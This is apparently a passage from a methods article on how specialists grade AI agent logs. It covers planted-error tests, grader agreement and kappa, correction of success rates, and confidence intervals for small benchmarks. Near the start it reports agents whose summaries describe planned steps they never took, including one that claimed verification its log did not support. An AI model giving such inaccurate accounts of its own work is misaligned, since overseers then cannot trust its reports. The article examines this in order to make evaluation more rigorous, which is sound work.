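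When an agent departed from its plan, its summary tended to resemble the plan more than the work it had done. A grader who reads the summary first may therefore expect to find steps that the agent planned but never took. Reading the log first avoids this and takes no extra work. A correct answer can also make a grader less suspicious. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes an agent that found the right essay title, but whose log did not support its claim to have independently verified every condition in the question.

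### Testing the graders with planted errors

Researchers can plant known errors in logs to measure how much their graders miss. For example, they could take a sound log of the ubiquitin simulation, remove the temperature from the simulation call, and see how many graders notice.

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) used this method with 12 experts who were rating teaching videos with help from an AI system. They replaced some of the system's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away on a five-point scale. They told the experts that the system could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores. The experts then recorded how much they agreed with each score. For a randomly chosen pair of one altered and one unaltered score, there was a 77% chance that the experts agreed less with the altered one, compared with 50% for guessing. The experts were clearly using their own judgement,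 but they missed some of the altered scores.

Planting errors takes expert time. Dong and colleagues altered 34 scores but discarded eight because the experts did not clearly agree or spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. In a tool-call log, a planted error must also carry through to later steps. If it changes the temperature but not the simulation results, graders may notice the inconsistency instead of the error. Graders must then spend time on altered runs that add nothing to the evaluation of the agent.

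The choice of errors also matters. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. People may miss different things, but a test for human graders should include omissions because the ubiquitin run contains one, the missing temperature.

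A grader can also notice an error and barely change the mark. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) planted seven errors in copies of a project, and only fabricated data lowered the model graders' marks substantially. It therefore helps to ask graders for a list of the faults they find as well as a verdict.

Planted errors are probably easier to catch than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested an automatic system that withholds doubtful answers to database questions. The system withheld 70% to 100% of answers with planted errors, depending on the kind of error, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model produced on its own. If human graders show a similar gap, a grader who catches 80% of planted errors may catch far fewer real ones.

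### Reasoning that isn't in the log

A log may contain little of the reasoning behind an answer. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Logging practices also limit what a grader can read. Only 11.5% of the programming sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained separate reasoning text. That text was typically about 40 characters long, probably because the software had saved only a summary.

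An agent's own explanation can suggest the wrong cause for an error. In one PHREEQC run, the agent wrote that 2.75065 "rounds to 2.750". A reader would naturally conclude that it didn't know how to round. Zhang and colleagues tested this by telling the agents to round correctly and not to cut off digits. Even with that instruction, when the full number rounded to the right option but its first digits matched a wrong one, GPT-5.2 chose the wrong option in 17 of 25 cases and GPT-5.1 in 14 of 19.

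Instructing the agents to take the answer from the simulation report instead removed the problem. Both models then answered correctly about 99% of the time when they had seen the right value. The problem therefore came mainly from which file the agents read, and nothing in their written reasoning revealed this.

Changing one thing and running the agent again is the best way to find out why it failed, but it can take many runs, and the rounding test alone took 632. Graders don't need to do this if they only have to decide whether an answer is right. If they give marks for method, they should base them on the calls and their results, not on the agent's account of its reasoning. Even the calls and results can be ambiguous. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), two people who read the same logs often disagreed about whether the agent had checked its own work.

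## Do two graders reach the same verdict?

Two specialists who read the same log can reach different verdicts because one misses an error or because they disagree about how much it matters. In the invented ubiquitin run, one grader might overlook the missing temperature and pass the run. Another might notice it and fail the run, and a third might notice it but pass the run because the radius is right. If a paper reports only one person's verdicts, readers can't tell how much the reported success rate depends on who did the grading.

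### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of runs on which two graders give the same verdict. Suppose two graders read the same 25 runs:

| | Second grader: success | Second grader: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader: success | 20 | 2 | 22 |
| First grader: failure | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 21 | 4 | 25 |

They agree on 22 of the 25 runs, or 88%. But both graders pass almost everything, so they would often agree even if neither had read the logs. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

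κ = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the graders would agree if each kept their own pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. The first grader passes 88% of the runs and the second passes 84%. By chance, both would pass a run 0.88 × 0.84 = 73.9% of the time and both would fail it 0.12 × 0.16 = 1.9% of the time, for a total of 75.8%. With an observed agreement of 0.880, kappa is (0.880 − 0.758) / (1 − 0.758), or about 0.50.

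A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the level expected by chance, and negative values are worse than chance. The 0.50 here is a warning, because the graders agreed on only two of the five runs that at least one of them failed.

The same raw agreement can produce very different kappas. If the graders had both passed 11 runs, both failed 11 and disagreed on the other three in the same way, raw agreement would still be 88% but kappa would be 0.76. When failures are rare, a single run can also change kappa a lot. If one of the two shared failures in the table had been a shared success, kappa would fall to 0.34. It therefore helps to publish the four counts along with the statistics.

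In one part of *MM-ToolSandBox*, a person and a model judge assessed whether the simulated user in each of 100 runs had behaved plausibly. The person passed 90 of the runs. The two agreed 77% of the time, whereas a judge that passed every run would have agreed with the person 90% of the time. Kappa was only 0.14.

### How well graders of agent runs agree

Most available figures on grader agreement come from agents that do everyday tasks on phones and computers. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, had nine graduate students decide whether phone agents had completed their tasks, with two to four students grading each run. For *MM-ToolSandBox*, three experts in tool-calling agents graded the same 100 runs. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, hired outside graders to assess an agent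 that uses websites. The graders first practised on ten runs with known verdicts.

In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), ten graduate AI researchers examined runs by agents that operate a computer. All the runs had failed, so the graders looked for the decisive mistake rather than choosing between pass and fail.

| Source | What the graders judged | Runs | Raw agreement | Kappa |
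|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Gu and colleagues (August 2026) | Success on phone tasks | 931 | 88.4% | About 0.77 (estimate) |
| *MM-ToolSandBox* (July 2026) | Success on tool-calling tasks | 100 | 89.3% | 0.78 |
| Rosset and colleagues (April 2026) | Success on web tasks | 103 | 79.6% | 0.57 |
| Hu and colleagues (October 2026) | The cause of a known failure | 619 | Up to 98.6% | 0.77 to 0.88 |

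The estimate for phone tasks assumes that every grader passed about 53% of the runs, the share that passed in the final data.

Graders dispute a fair number of runs even where the agreement figures are better. When three graders split on a pass or fail, two of the three possible pairs disagree. The pairwise figures for *MM-ToolSandBox* therefore imply that the experts split two to one on 16 of the 100 runs.

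The web graders may have agreed less because their tasks left more room for interpretation. Rosset and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a restaurant table through one booking site and gets it through another, which would satisfy some users but not others. The *MM-ToolSandBox* experts worked from written completion criteria for each task and a list of the differences between the expected and actual database. These probably settled many doubtful cases, although the tasks and graders also differed.

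### Graders agree less about the steps

For each run, the web graders decided whether a reasonable user would consider the task done (the outcome) and whether the agent had worked well (the process). When judging the process, they did not blame the agent for obstacles such as a sold-out product or a page that required a login. They agreed on 79.6% of the outcomes (kappa 0.57) but only 72.8% of the processes (kappa 0.45).

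The graders also used a rubric to score each process from 0 to 1. Two graders' scores for the same run differed by 0.21 on average. When Rosset and colleagues counted 0.8 or more as a pass, agreement fell to 68.9% and kappa to 0.36, because small differences near the cutoff became opposite verdicts. This is a reason to be cautious about marks out of 100, such as those the Quntur graders gave. Averaging over many runs cancels out some differences between graders, but it doesn't correct for one grader being consistently stricter.

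Agreement also depends on the number and clarity of the categories. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 simulated agent logs, each labelled safe or unsafe, and records where the danger came from, what the agent did wrong and what harm resulted. Three graduate students independently labelled 50 of the unsafe logs. Their labels matched the published ones 84.7% of the time for both the source of the danger and the harm, but 67.3% for what the agent did wrong, which had 14 possible answers, some of them close in meaning.

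A full audit of the 1,000 logs showed the same pattern. The reviewers changed only five of the safe-or-unsafe verdicts but made 165 corrections to the finer labels. However, they were correcting existing labels, and people may accept a label they would not have chosen themselves, so five changes could understate the real disagreement.

In *MiraMind* (2025), two evaluators of 100 reasoning records about mental health agreed 83% to 92% of the time, depending on the question. They had more borderline cases when judging whether each step was necessary, since a step can be useful without being essential. Graders who only need a success rate can avoid some of these disputes by grading pass or fail, though this loses information about partial success. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), replacing three grades with two raised agreement between people and model judges by about 20 percentage points.

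### Evidence from medicine and chemistry

Specialists don't necessarily agree more than graders of everyday tasks. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three physicians who had not helped write the rubrics graded a model's answers to 159 questions about 53 diseases and conditions, making 1,296 judgements, one for each criterion. The researchers compared each physician's judgements with a reference based on the other two, and a fourth physician settled disagreements between those two. The average kappa was 0.81, but the individual physicians' values were between 0.48 and 0.69 for criteria about applying evidence to the patient.

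These physicians graded written answers, not agent runs. For health agents that talk to patients, *PatientAgentBench* (2026) found that clinicians agreed with one another no better than they agreed with a panel of model judges. The panel's scores were within one level of the clinicians' scores 79% to 93% of the time, though counting near misses makes agreement look higher. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) used an even looser standard when it compared clinicians with a model judge on reports about ten hospital cases, counting scores up to two points apart as agreement.

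In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) tested agents that plan chemistry experiments to work out how a simulated reaction proceeds. Two researchers with chemistry expertise scored 60 records of the agents' reasoning from 0 to 2 on whether each proposed experiment would distinguish between the candidate explanations, and whether the agent predicted what each explanation implied. Kuroki and colleagues compared these scores with those of model judges and found clearer support for the model judges' scores on the predictions than on the choice of experiment. This comparison doesn't measure how much the two researchers agreed with each other.

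Graders of molecular simulations may not reach the 88% agreement found for phone tasks. Whether a phone agent has set an alarm is usually easy to check. Judging whether a chosen approximation suits a molecule is more like answering the question about applying evidence, on which the physicians agreed least.

### Stakes, expectations and shifting criteria

High agreement doesn't show that the verdicts are right, because two graders can make the same mistake. If both read only the final answer of the ubiquitin run, they will agree that it passes. This is a particular concern when researchers grade their own system. Quntur's authors, for example, graded it themselves and may share views about how a good calculation should look. Even honest graders can give their own system the benefit of the doubt in borderline cases, and a second grader from the same team may do the same.

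Outside graders who know which system produced a run may also expect more from a famous model and look less carefully for mistakes. The four clinicians who graded the oncology agent worked independently but knew what they were assessing, so their majority vote reduced individual errors but did not remove shared expectations.

Seeing someone else's verdict can strongly affect a grader's own. Rosset and colleagues showed the web graders an AI system's verdicts and reasons after the graders had recorded their own verdicts. The graders then changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, nearly always from success to failure.

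Many of these changes were probably improvements. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. One grader trusted the result because the agent had set all the right filters, but the AI system pointed out a cheaper car in the same list. The grader later described a habit of giving too much credit to work that looked methodical. Still, some graders may have changed their verdicts because an explanation sounded confident, and the number of changes doesn't separate those cases from corrections.

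Raw agreement on outcomes rose from 79.6% to 82.5% after the graders saw the AI system's verdicts, but kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.53. The graders marked more runs as failures the second time, so they would have agreed more often by chance. The published figures imply that chance agreement rose from about 53% to 63%.

Using a single grader leaves no way to measure disagreement between graders. The grader can at least mark some runs again a few weeks later without looking at the first verdicts. This would reveal inconsistency, but not a standard that is consistently too strict or too lenient.

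Graders can also change the criteria after seeing the results. For example, one of the ten invented ubiquitin runs gave a right answer at the wrong temperature. A researcher who sees this might decide that temperature doesn't matter, which would raise the success rate from 50% to 60%. The decision might be sensible, but the researcher would have made it already knowing whom it would help.

Some changes to the criteria should be allowed, because reading runs often reveals that a criterion is unclear or wrong. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) handled this well in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, when they developed categories for describing what agents do. Two of them first discussed 30 sentences from research papers and clarified the definitions. Then, without changing the definitions further, they independently classified 20 new sentences. Kappa was 0.87 for ten broad categories and 0.72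 for 46 narrower ones. Agreement on the first 30 sentences would have been less informative, because they had already discussed them.

### Blinding, double grading and adjudication

Researchers can reduce these problems by hiding the system's identity from graders (blinding), having two people grade each run independently, and asking a third to settle disagreements (adjudication). Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did all three in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, a study of phone agents at risky moments, such as on a payment screen. Two professionals familiar with mobile apps classified each agent's next action as safe, unsafe or useless, and could flag a case as ambiguous. They could see the user's request, the earlier steps and the screen, but not the model's name, the reference answer, the automatic score or each other's verdicts.

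The researchers calculated agreement before the third expert resolved any disputes, after which it would have been 100% by construction. The two professionals agreed on 86.1% of 158 representative actions (kappa 0.78) and 85.0% of 40 borderline ones (kappa 0.75). The 40 borderline cases are too few to estimate kappa precisely, and its 95% confidence interval (a range of plausible values) ran from 0.57 to 0.91. Each case was a single action, which is easier to read than a long run.

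Blinding is harder for whole logs of specialised agents. Someone has to remove the system's name from every file, and the graders may still recognise the system. A log from Quntur, which has 58 specialised agents, would look very different from one from Claude Code. Researchers may be able to blind only the final reports and files, and have people who built neither system grade the logs. They can also test the blinding by asking the graders to guess which system produced each run, and treat it as failed if most of the guesses are right.

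Grading every run twice doubles the experts' work. Suppose two agents attempt 25 tasks each and a grader needs 20 minutes per run. One person can grade the 50 runs in about 17 hours, and a second needs another 17. If they disagree on 12% of the runs, a third expert has six to settle, which adds two hours. Preparing the criteria also takes time. Gao and colleagues report that their categories took the main annotator more than 20 hours, the second more than ten and each of the other four more than six.

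Double-grading only a sample takes less work. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes a protocol that fixes the criteria before choosing 60 runs that cover every kind of task, outcome and score. Two experts grade the runs without knowing which agent produced them or seeing the automatic results, and a third settles disagreements after reading both experts' reasons. A sample chosen this way is good for finding unclear criteria, but it may contain a larger share of difficult cases than the full set. A random sample gives a better estimate of how often the graders would disagree overall.

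Discussion between the graders, which Wang, Gu and colleagues used for the phone tasks, costs less than hiring a third expert. It also lets one grader correct a simple oversight by pointing to the line the other missed. But the more senior or more insistent grader may prevail. A majority vote among three graders avoids this, but all three must read every run.

### What grader errors do to a success rate

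Grading errors don't necessarily cancel out. Let *T* be the true success rate and *O* the observed one. If the graders pass a share *s* of the true successes and wrongly pass a share *f* of the true failures, then:

*O* = *sT* + *f*(1 − *T*)

Suppose graders pass 95% of true successes and 25% of true failures. An agent that really succeeds half the time scores 0.95 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 60%. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 81%. The better agent's score is only one point too high, but the weaker agent's is ten points too high because it has more failures for the graders to pass by mistake.

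The true gap of 30 points therefore shrinks to 21. In general, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by *s* − *f*, which is 0.70 here. With these error rates, the score is too high when the true success rate is below 83% and too low when it is above.

The ranking is still right in this example because the graders treat both agents alike. If they don't, two equally good agents can get different scores. Suppose each agent succeeds half the time, and the graders pass 95% of both agents' successes. If they wrongly pass 25% of their own agent's failures but only 10% of the rival's, their agent scores 60% and the rival 52.5%. Blinding is meant to prevent this kind of error.

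Kappa doesn't show whether a grader is too strict or too lenient. When several model judges graded the 100 runs in *MM-ToolSandBox*, two had similar kappas against the experts' majority verdict, 0.71 and 0.74. The experts had passed 44 runs. One judge passed 32 of those and two of the other 56, for a success rate of 34%. The other judge passed 41 of the 44 and ten of the 56, for a success rate of 51%. Two human graders could differ in the same way.

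### Correcting the score

If *s* and *f* are known, rearranging the formula gives the true success rate:

*T* = (*O* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

For the observed 60%, this gives (0.60 − 0.25) / (0.95 − 0.25) = 50%. To estimate *s* and *f*, researchers need a sample of runs with more trustworthy verdicts, for example from a blinded panel with adjudication. The graders' results on planted errors can also help estimate *f*, but the estimate will probably be too low because planted errors tend to be easier to catch.

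Rosset and colleagues rechecked 30 runs that human graders had passed in AgentRewardBench, an earlier collection of web-agent logs, and judged eight of them to be failures. They call this a false-positive rate of 27%, but it is the share of passes that were wrong. It is easy to use this figure by mistake for *f*, the share of failures that passed, in the formula.

The original graders passed 312 of the 595 runs that ended within the step limit. If 27% of those passes were wrong, about 83 of these runs should have failed. Adding the 283 runs that the graders failed gives about 366 true failures, so *f* would be 83/366, or 23%. The success rate on the 595 runs would fall from 52% to 38%. This assumes that the graders never failed a run that deserved to pass.

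The original graders had agreed 89.3% of the time, so graders can agree often and still get the success rate badly wrong. But the recheck relied on one expert applying Rosset and colleagues' own guidelines, so some of the eight runs may reflect a stricter standard rather than mistakes by the original graders.

The correction is unstable when *f* is estimated from a few runs. Suppose the graders wrongly passed five of 20 known failures, which gives the 25% used above. If they had happened to pass three or seven, the corrected success rate would be 56% or 42% instead of 50%. The correction also becomes less stable as *s* and *f* get closer. With *s* at 70% and *f* at 50%, each percentage point of error in the observed score becomes five points in the corrected one. If *s* and *f* are equal, the verdicts contain no information about success and the formula divides by zero.

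The correction can also produce an impossible score. With the original error rates, an observed score of 20% becomes −7%. This can happen by chance, or because the error rates were measured on a different kind of run from those being scored. Graders who catch nearly every crash may miss most silent errors, so an *f* measured on an older agent that often crashed would be too low for a newer one that fails silently. With only 25 runs, researchers can usually do better by having a second expert regrade them all than by correcting the total.

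## What can be concluded from twenty or thirty tasks?

Even if every verdict is right, a success rate from 25 tasks is uncertain, because another 25 tasks of the same kind would probably have given a different rate. Small samples are common because grading by hand is slow. At the invented rate of 20 minutes per run used earlier, grading 25 runs takes about eight hours and grading 1,000 takes about 333 hours.

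Writing tasks also takes a lot of work and money. Ferber and colleagues had to build their 20 cancer cases by hand while complying with data protection rules, and they name the small sample as their study's most notable limitation. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, mention a collection of 510 annotated legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million. Automatic grading therefore removes only part of the work. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Verified Autonomy in Quantum Engineering*, graded agents with a program, but their test has only 49 tasks because experts had to write every one.

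### What a confidence interval means

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the tasks in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of tasks. The agent's true success rate is the rate it would achieve over that population, and the rate observed in the test estimates it.

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method meant to capture the true rate in about 95% of repeated studies, each using new tasks. The share of intervals that actually contain the true rate is the method's coverage. If coverage is only 80%, calling the results 95% intervals overstates their reliability.

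The interval's width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks. For an agent that succeeds on 72% of its tasks, the interval is about 33 percentage points wide with 25 tasks and 17 points wide with 100.

### Four ways to calculate the interval

Most researchers who report an interval use the normal approximation. If *p* is the observed success rate and *n* the number of tasks, the 95% interval is:

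*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the observed rate would typically vary from one sample of tasks to another. The formula works well for thousands of tasks but can fail badly for a few. If an agent succeeds on 10 tasks out of 10, *p* = 1, so the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if ten successes proved that the agent never fails. For 19 successes out of 20, the interval runs from 85% to an impossible 105%.

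The Wilson interval avoids both problems by calculating the standard error from each candidate for the true rate, θ, instead of from the observed rate. It contains every θ that satisfies:

|*p* − θ| ≤ 1.96 √(θ(1 − θ)/*n*)

For 10 out of 10, squaring both sides and dividing by 1 − θ gives 1 − θ ≤ 0.384θ, so θ must be at least 1/1.384, or 72%. In general, with *z* = 1.96, the solution is:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

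The exact, or Clopper-Pearson, interval uses the probability of each possible number of successes without approximation. Its lower limit is the true success rate θ at which a result at least as good as the observed one would happen 2.5% of the time. For 10 successes in 10 tasks, θ¹⁰ = 0.025, so the lower limit is 69%.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each true success rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. If every rate was equally plausible, the updated distribution after *S* successes in *n* tasks is Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *n* − *S*), and the interval contains its middle 95%. Given that prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of being inside the interval. Ordinary confidence intervals don't justify this interpretation, though people often read them this way.

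| Method | 10 of 10 | 18 of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 100% to 100% | 54% to 90% |
| Wilson | 72% to 100% | 52% to 86% |
| Exact | 69% to 100% | 51% to 88% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 72% to 99.8% | 52% to 86% |

The choice of interval method matters most when an agent passes or fails nearly every task. For 18 passes out of 25, the four methods give similar intervals, all of them wide.

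### Which intervals hold up in simulations

Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods on simulated results, where they knew the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 tasks), and they repeated the experiment five times. They counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate.

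The normal interval fell short of its claimed coverage at every test size. Even with 100 tasks, the 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also did poorly. If an agent passes all ten tasks, every resample is also ten passes, so the bootstrap interval has zero width, like the normal one. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their claimed coverage even in small tests, while the exact interval was wider than necessary.

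The failures also occur with real agents. Bowyer and colleagues calculated intervals for a 20-question test in which agents had to spell strings of letters using 26 tools, one for each letter. Some of the normal-approximation intervals had zero width, and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) uses similar simulations to choose the default methods for evalstats, a free software package for analysing AI evaluations. They used 12 true rates between 2% and 98%, many of them near the ends of the scale, where intervals are hardest to get right.

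| 95% interval | Average coverage with 15 tasks | Lowest coverage in any scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 69.1% | 16.6% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 90.8% |
| Exact | 98.6% | 95.0% |

The normal interval did worst with a true success rate of 2%, because an agent with that rate will usually fail every task in a small test, and the interval then runs from 0% to 0%. The normal interval did better on small samples from real benchmark results, but its coverage with 15 tasks was still only 84.9%.

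Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals alongside the Wilson interval, but their coverage figures are averages over all true rates. In Arawjo's simulations, two Bayesian intervals also had good average coverage, but their worst-case coverage was 81% and 89%. The Wilson interval is therefore a good default for a single success rate. The exact interval suits researchers who want guaranteed coverage and can accept a wider range.

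Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for 15 to 100 tasks and advises against bootstrap intervals below 100. Below 15 tasks, evalstats reports no statistics. That cutoff is partly a judgement, since the exact interval keeps its guarantee for any number of tasks. Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal interval for tests with thousands of questions, but deliberately avoid naming the number of tasks above which it becomes safe. They therefore disagree with Miller, who recommends the normal formula, less than their title suggests.

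Readers should also check the confidence level. Guo and colleagues draw 68% Wilson intervals, which are about half as wide as 95% intervals. Someone who assumes the usual 95% will think the results are much more precise than they are.

### MDCrow's two best models

MDCrow was accurate on 18 of 25 prompts with GPT-4o (Wilson interval 52% to 86%) and on 17 of 25 with Llama 3 405B (48% to 83%). With GPT-4o, its true success rate on such prompts could therefore be little more than half or above five in six. The results also give almost no reason to prefer GPT-4o to Llama, because with a uniform prior for each model, the probability that GPT-4o has the higher true rate is only about 60%.

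Campbell and colleagues accept that GPT-4o is statistically indistinguishable from the Llama and Claude models. But they write in their conclusion that MDCrow "can now automatically assess hypotheses with 72% accuracy", as if the rate they observed were the agent's known accuracy.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

When two agents have attempted the same tasks, Miller recommends pairing their results by task and analysing the differences. Checking whether the agents' intervals overlap is a poor way to compare them. Some tasks are hard for both agents and others are easy for both, and the check counts this shared variation in difficulty as uncertainty about which agent is better.

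Suppose agents A and B attempt the same 25 tasks:

| | B succeeds | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| A fails | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Total | 11 | 14 | 25 |

A succeeded on 64% of the 25 tasks and B on 44%. On 18 tasks both succeeded or both failed, so those tasks don't favour either agent. A won six of the other seven. If the agents were equally good, each of these seven tasks would be equally likely to go to A or B, and the probability of A winning at least six would be (7 + 1)/128, or 6.25%. B could equally have had such a lead, so the two-sided test doubles this to give *p* = 0.125. By the usual standard of *p* < 0.05, this 20-point lead is not enough to conclude that A is better.

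This is the exact version of McNemar's test. It can't give a *p* below 0.05 unless the agents differ on at least six tasks, and if they differ on only six, the same agent must win all of them. Arawjo recommends a less cautious version, the mid-*p* test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. Here it gives 0.07, still above 0.05.

An interval for the size of the lead is more informative than a *p*-value, but with 25 tasks the choice of formula can change the conclusion:

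| Method | 95% interval for A's lead |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation, results not paired | −7 to 47 points |
| Normal approximation, results paired | 0.4 to 39.6 points |
| Bonett-Price, results paired | −2 to 39 points |

Pairing makes the interval much narrower. The paired normal interval, which Miller recommends, just excludes zero, so a researcher using it would conclude that A is better. The Bonett-Price interval, which adds one task to each of the two counts of disagreements before applying a similar formula, includes zero. Arawjo prefers it for small tests because its coverage never fell below 90% in the simulations. A is probably better, but a few more tasks could change that conclusion.

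Reports often omit the task-by-task results that a paired test needs, but the totals still limit the possible *p*-values. GPT-4o succeeded on one more MDCrow prompt than Llama did, so the exact test gives *p* = 1 however the results pair up. MDCrow succeeded on 11 more of the 25 prompts than GPT-4o with only a Python interpreter, which succeeded on seven. If MDCrow succeeded on all seven of those prompts as well as 11 others, *p* is 0.001. In the least favourable case, the two agents never succeeded on the same prompt, and *p* is 0.043. MDCrow's advantage over this baseline is therefore statistically significant for any pairing.

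### How many tasks a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a study detects a real difference of a given size. For two agents with true success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ that attempt separate sets of tasks, the number of tasks per agent for 80% power at the 5% level is about:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Distinguishing an agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks from one that succeeds on 70% takes 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21)/0.01, or roughly 290 tasks per agent. The constant 7.85 is approximately (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. A specialist would need about 193 hours to grade all 580 runs at 20 minutes each. With only 25 tasks per agent, the chance of detecting the same 10-point difference is about 13%. A study of that size has 80% power only if the gap is at least about 36 points, such as 80% against 44%.

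Giving both agents the same tasks reduces the number needed. If one agent succeeds and the other fails on a share *d* of the tasks, the term in square brackets becomes *d* − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)². When *d* is 20%, it takes about 150 tasks to distinguish success rates of 80% and 70%. If the agents' successes were unrelated, *d* would be 38% and using the same tasks would not reduce the number.

Miller suggests that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000 questions. In Miller's example, detecting a difference of three points takes 969, even with pairing. That is good advice for automatically graded tests that compare similar models. For a specialised agent, researchers can instead ask beforehand what difference would matter to a user. If a user would switch agents only for a gain of 30 or 40 points, a few dozen tasks may be enough.

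Finding no difference is also weak evidence when a study has low power. Ferber and colleagues compared their oncology agent's performance across patients' sex, age and origin, and found that it varied mainly with the number of tools a case required. This is reassuring, but with only 20 cases they could easily have missed a moderate difference between groups of patients.

### When results come in clusters

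All these formulas assume that the results are independent. The 91% figure for the oncology agent comes from 245 paragraphs about 20 patients. If the agent mismeasures a patient's tumour, several paragraphs about that patient may be wrong, so another paragraph about the same patient adds less information than a paragraph about a new patient.

Survey statisticians describe this loss with the design effect:

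1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of results per cluster and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. The effective sample size is the number of results divided by the design effect. The oncology study averages 12.25 paragraphs per patient. If we assume ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 11.25 × 0.2 = 3.25, and the 245 paragraphs provide about as much information as 75 independent ones.

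| Assumed ρ | Effective sample size | Approximate 95% Wilson interval for 91% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 245 | 87% to 94% |
| 0.2 | 75 | 82% to 96% |
| 0.5 | 37 | 78% to 97% |
| 1 | 20 | 71% to 98% |

When ρ is 1, the paragraphs about a patient are either all right or all wrong, so the study has only 20 independent results. The formula assumes clusters of equal size, and unequal clusters usually reduce the effective sample size further.

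A ρ of 0.2 is plausible but far from certain. Miller calculated standard errors with and without an adjustment for clusters on three large tests. Two of the tests group questions by reading passage, and the third translates each question into several languages. The adjusted standard error was between 1.1 and 3.05 times the unadjusted one. Given the cluster sizes, these ratios imply a ρ between about 0.1 and 0.5. In the most extreme case, 9,622 questions about 588 passages provided about as much information as 1,030 independent questions.

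Researchers who have the individual verdicts don't need to assume ρ. Miller's adjusted formula uses the verdicts to measure whether those in the same cluster tend to fall above or below the average together. But it still relies on the normal approximation, and in Bowyer and colleagues' simulations its intervals contained the true value too rarely when there was little data. Only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate had the right coverage at every sample size. A simpler option is to have the graders give one verdict per patient and report a success rate out of 20.

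Clusters can be less obvious in a set of separate tasks. Campbell and colleagues also tested MDCrow on ten prompts, each adding one subtask to the previous one, and wrote every prompt in two styles. Two Claude models repeatedly left out the pressure, which spoiled many of these runs, so each model's 20 runs give much less information about that model than 20 unrelated tasks would.

Repeated attempts at the same task also form a cluster. In Guo and colleagues' test, each system attempted 39 pass-or-fail tasks three times, and the best system passed on 78% of its attempts. Treating its 117 attempts as independent gives a 95% Wilson interval of 70% to 85%. If the three attempts at each task always had the same result, the interval would be 63% to 88%.

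### What no interval repairs

A confidence interval accounts for chance in which tasks were drawn, but an agent's builders rarely draw tasks at random. They write them, usually with a good idea of what the agent can do. The population in Miller's framework is then something like "tasks these builders would think of", so the interval doesn't apply to other users' requests.

Campbell and colleagues, for example, wrote MDCrow's prompts and chose the papers in the agent's literature library to suit them, so a user with a different question might find no relevant paper there. They acknowledge that the tasks covered only routine, short simulations of proteins in common solvents. The interval of 52% to 86% applies at best to prompts like these, with a library prepared in advance.

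Selection can also make a test too hard. The experts who wrote Guo and colleagues' tasks included realistic traps, such as a lab notebook with outdated calibrations. These traps help separate strong agents from weak ones, but agents might succeed more often in a laboratory where such traps are rare. Having outsiders write the tasks, or sampling real requests from users, would make the test more representative of the work of interest.

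Builders can also overstate an agent's success rate if they measure it on the same tasks they used to improve it. Suppose they try eight versions of a prompt, each with a true success rate of 60%, and test each version on 20 tasks. If the results are independent, the best version will score about 75% on average, just by luck. An interval around that 75% will be centred on the wrong number. Builders can avoid this by choosing the version on one set of tasks and reporting its score on a second, unused set.

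Campbell and colleagues handled one such temptation well. When a default pressure improved the Claude models' scores, they reported the improved scores separately from their main results.

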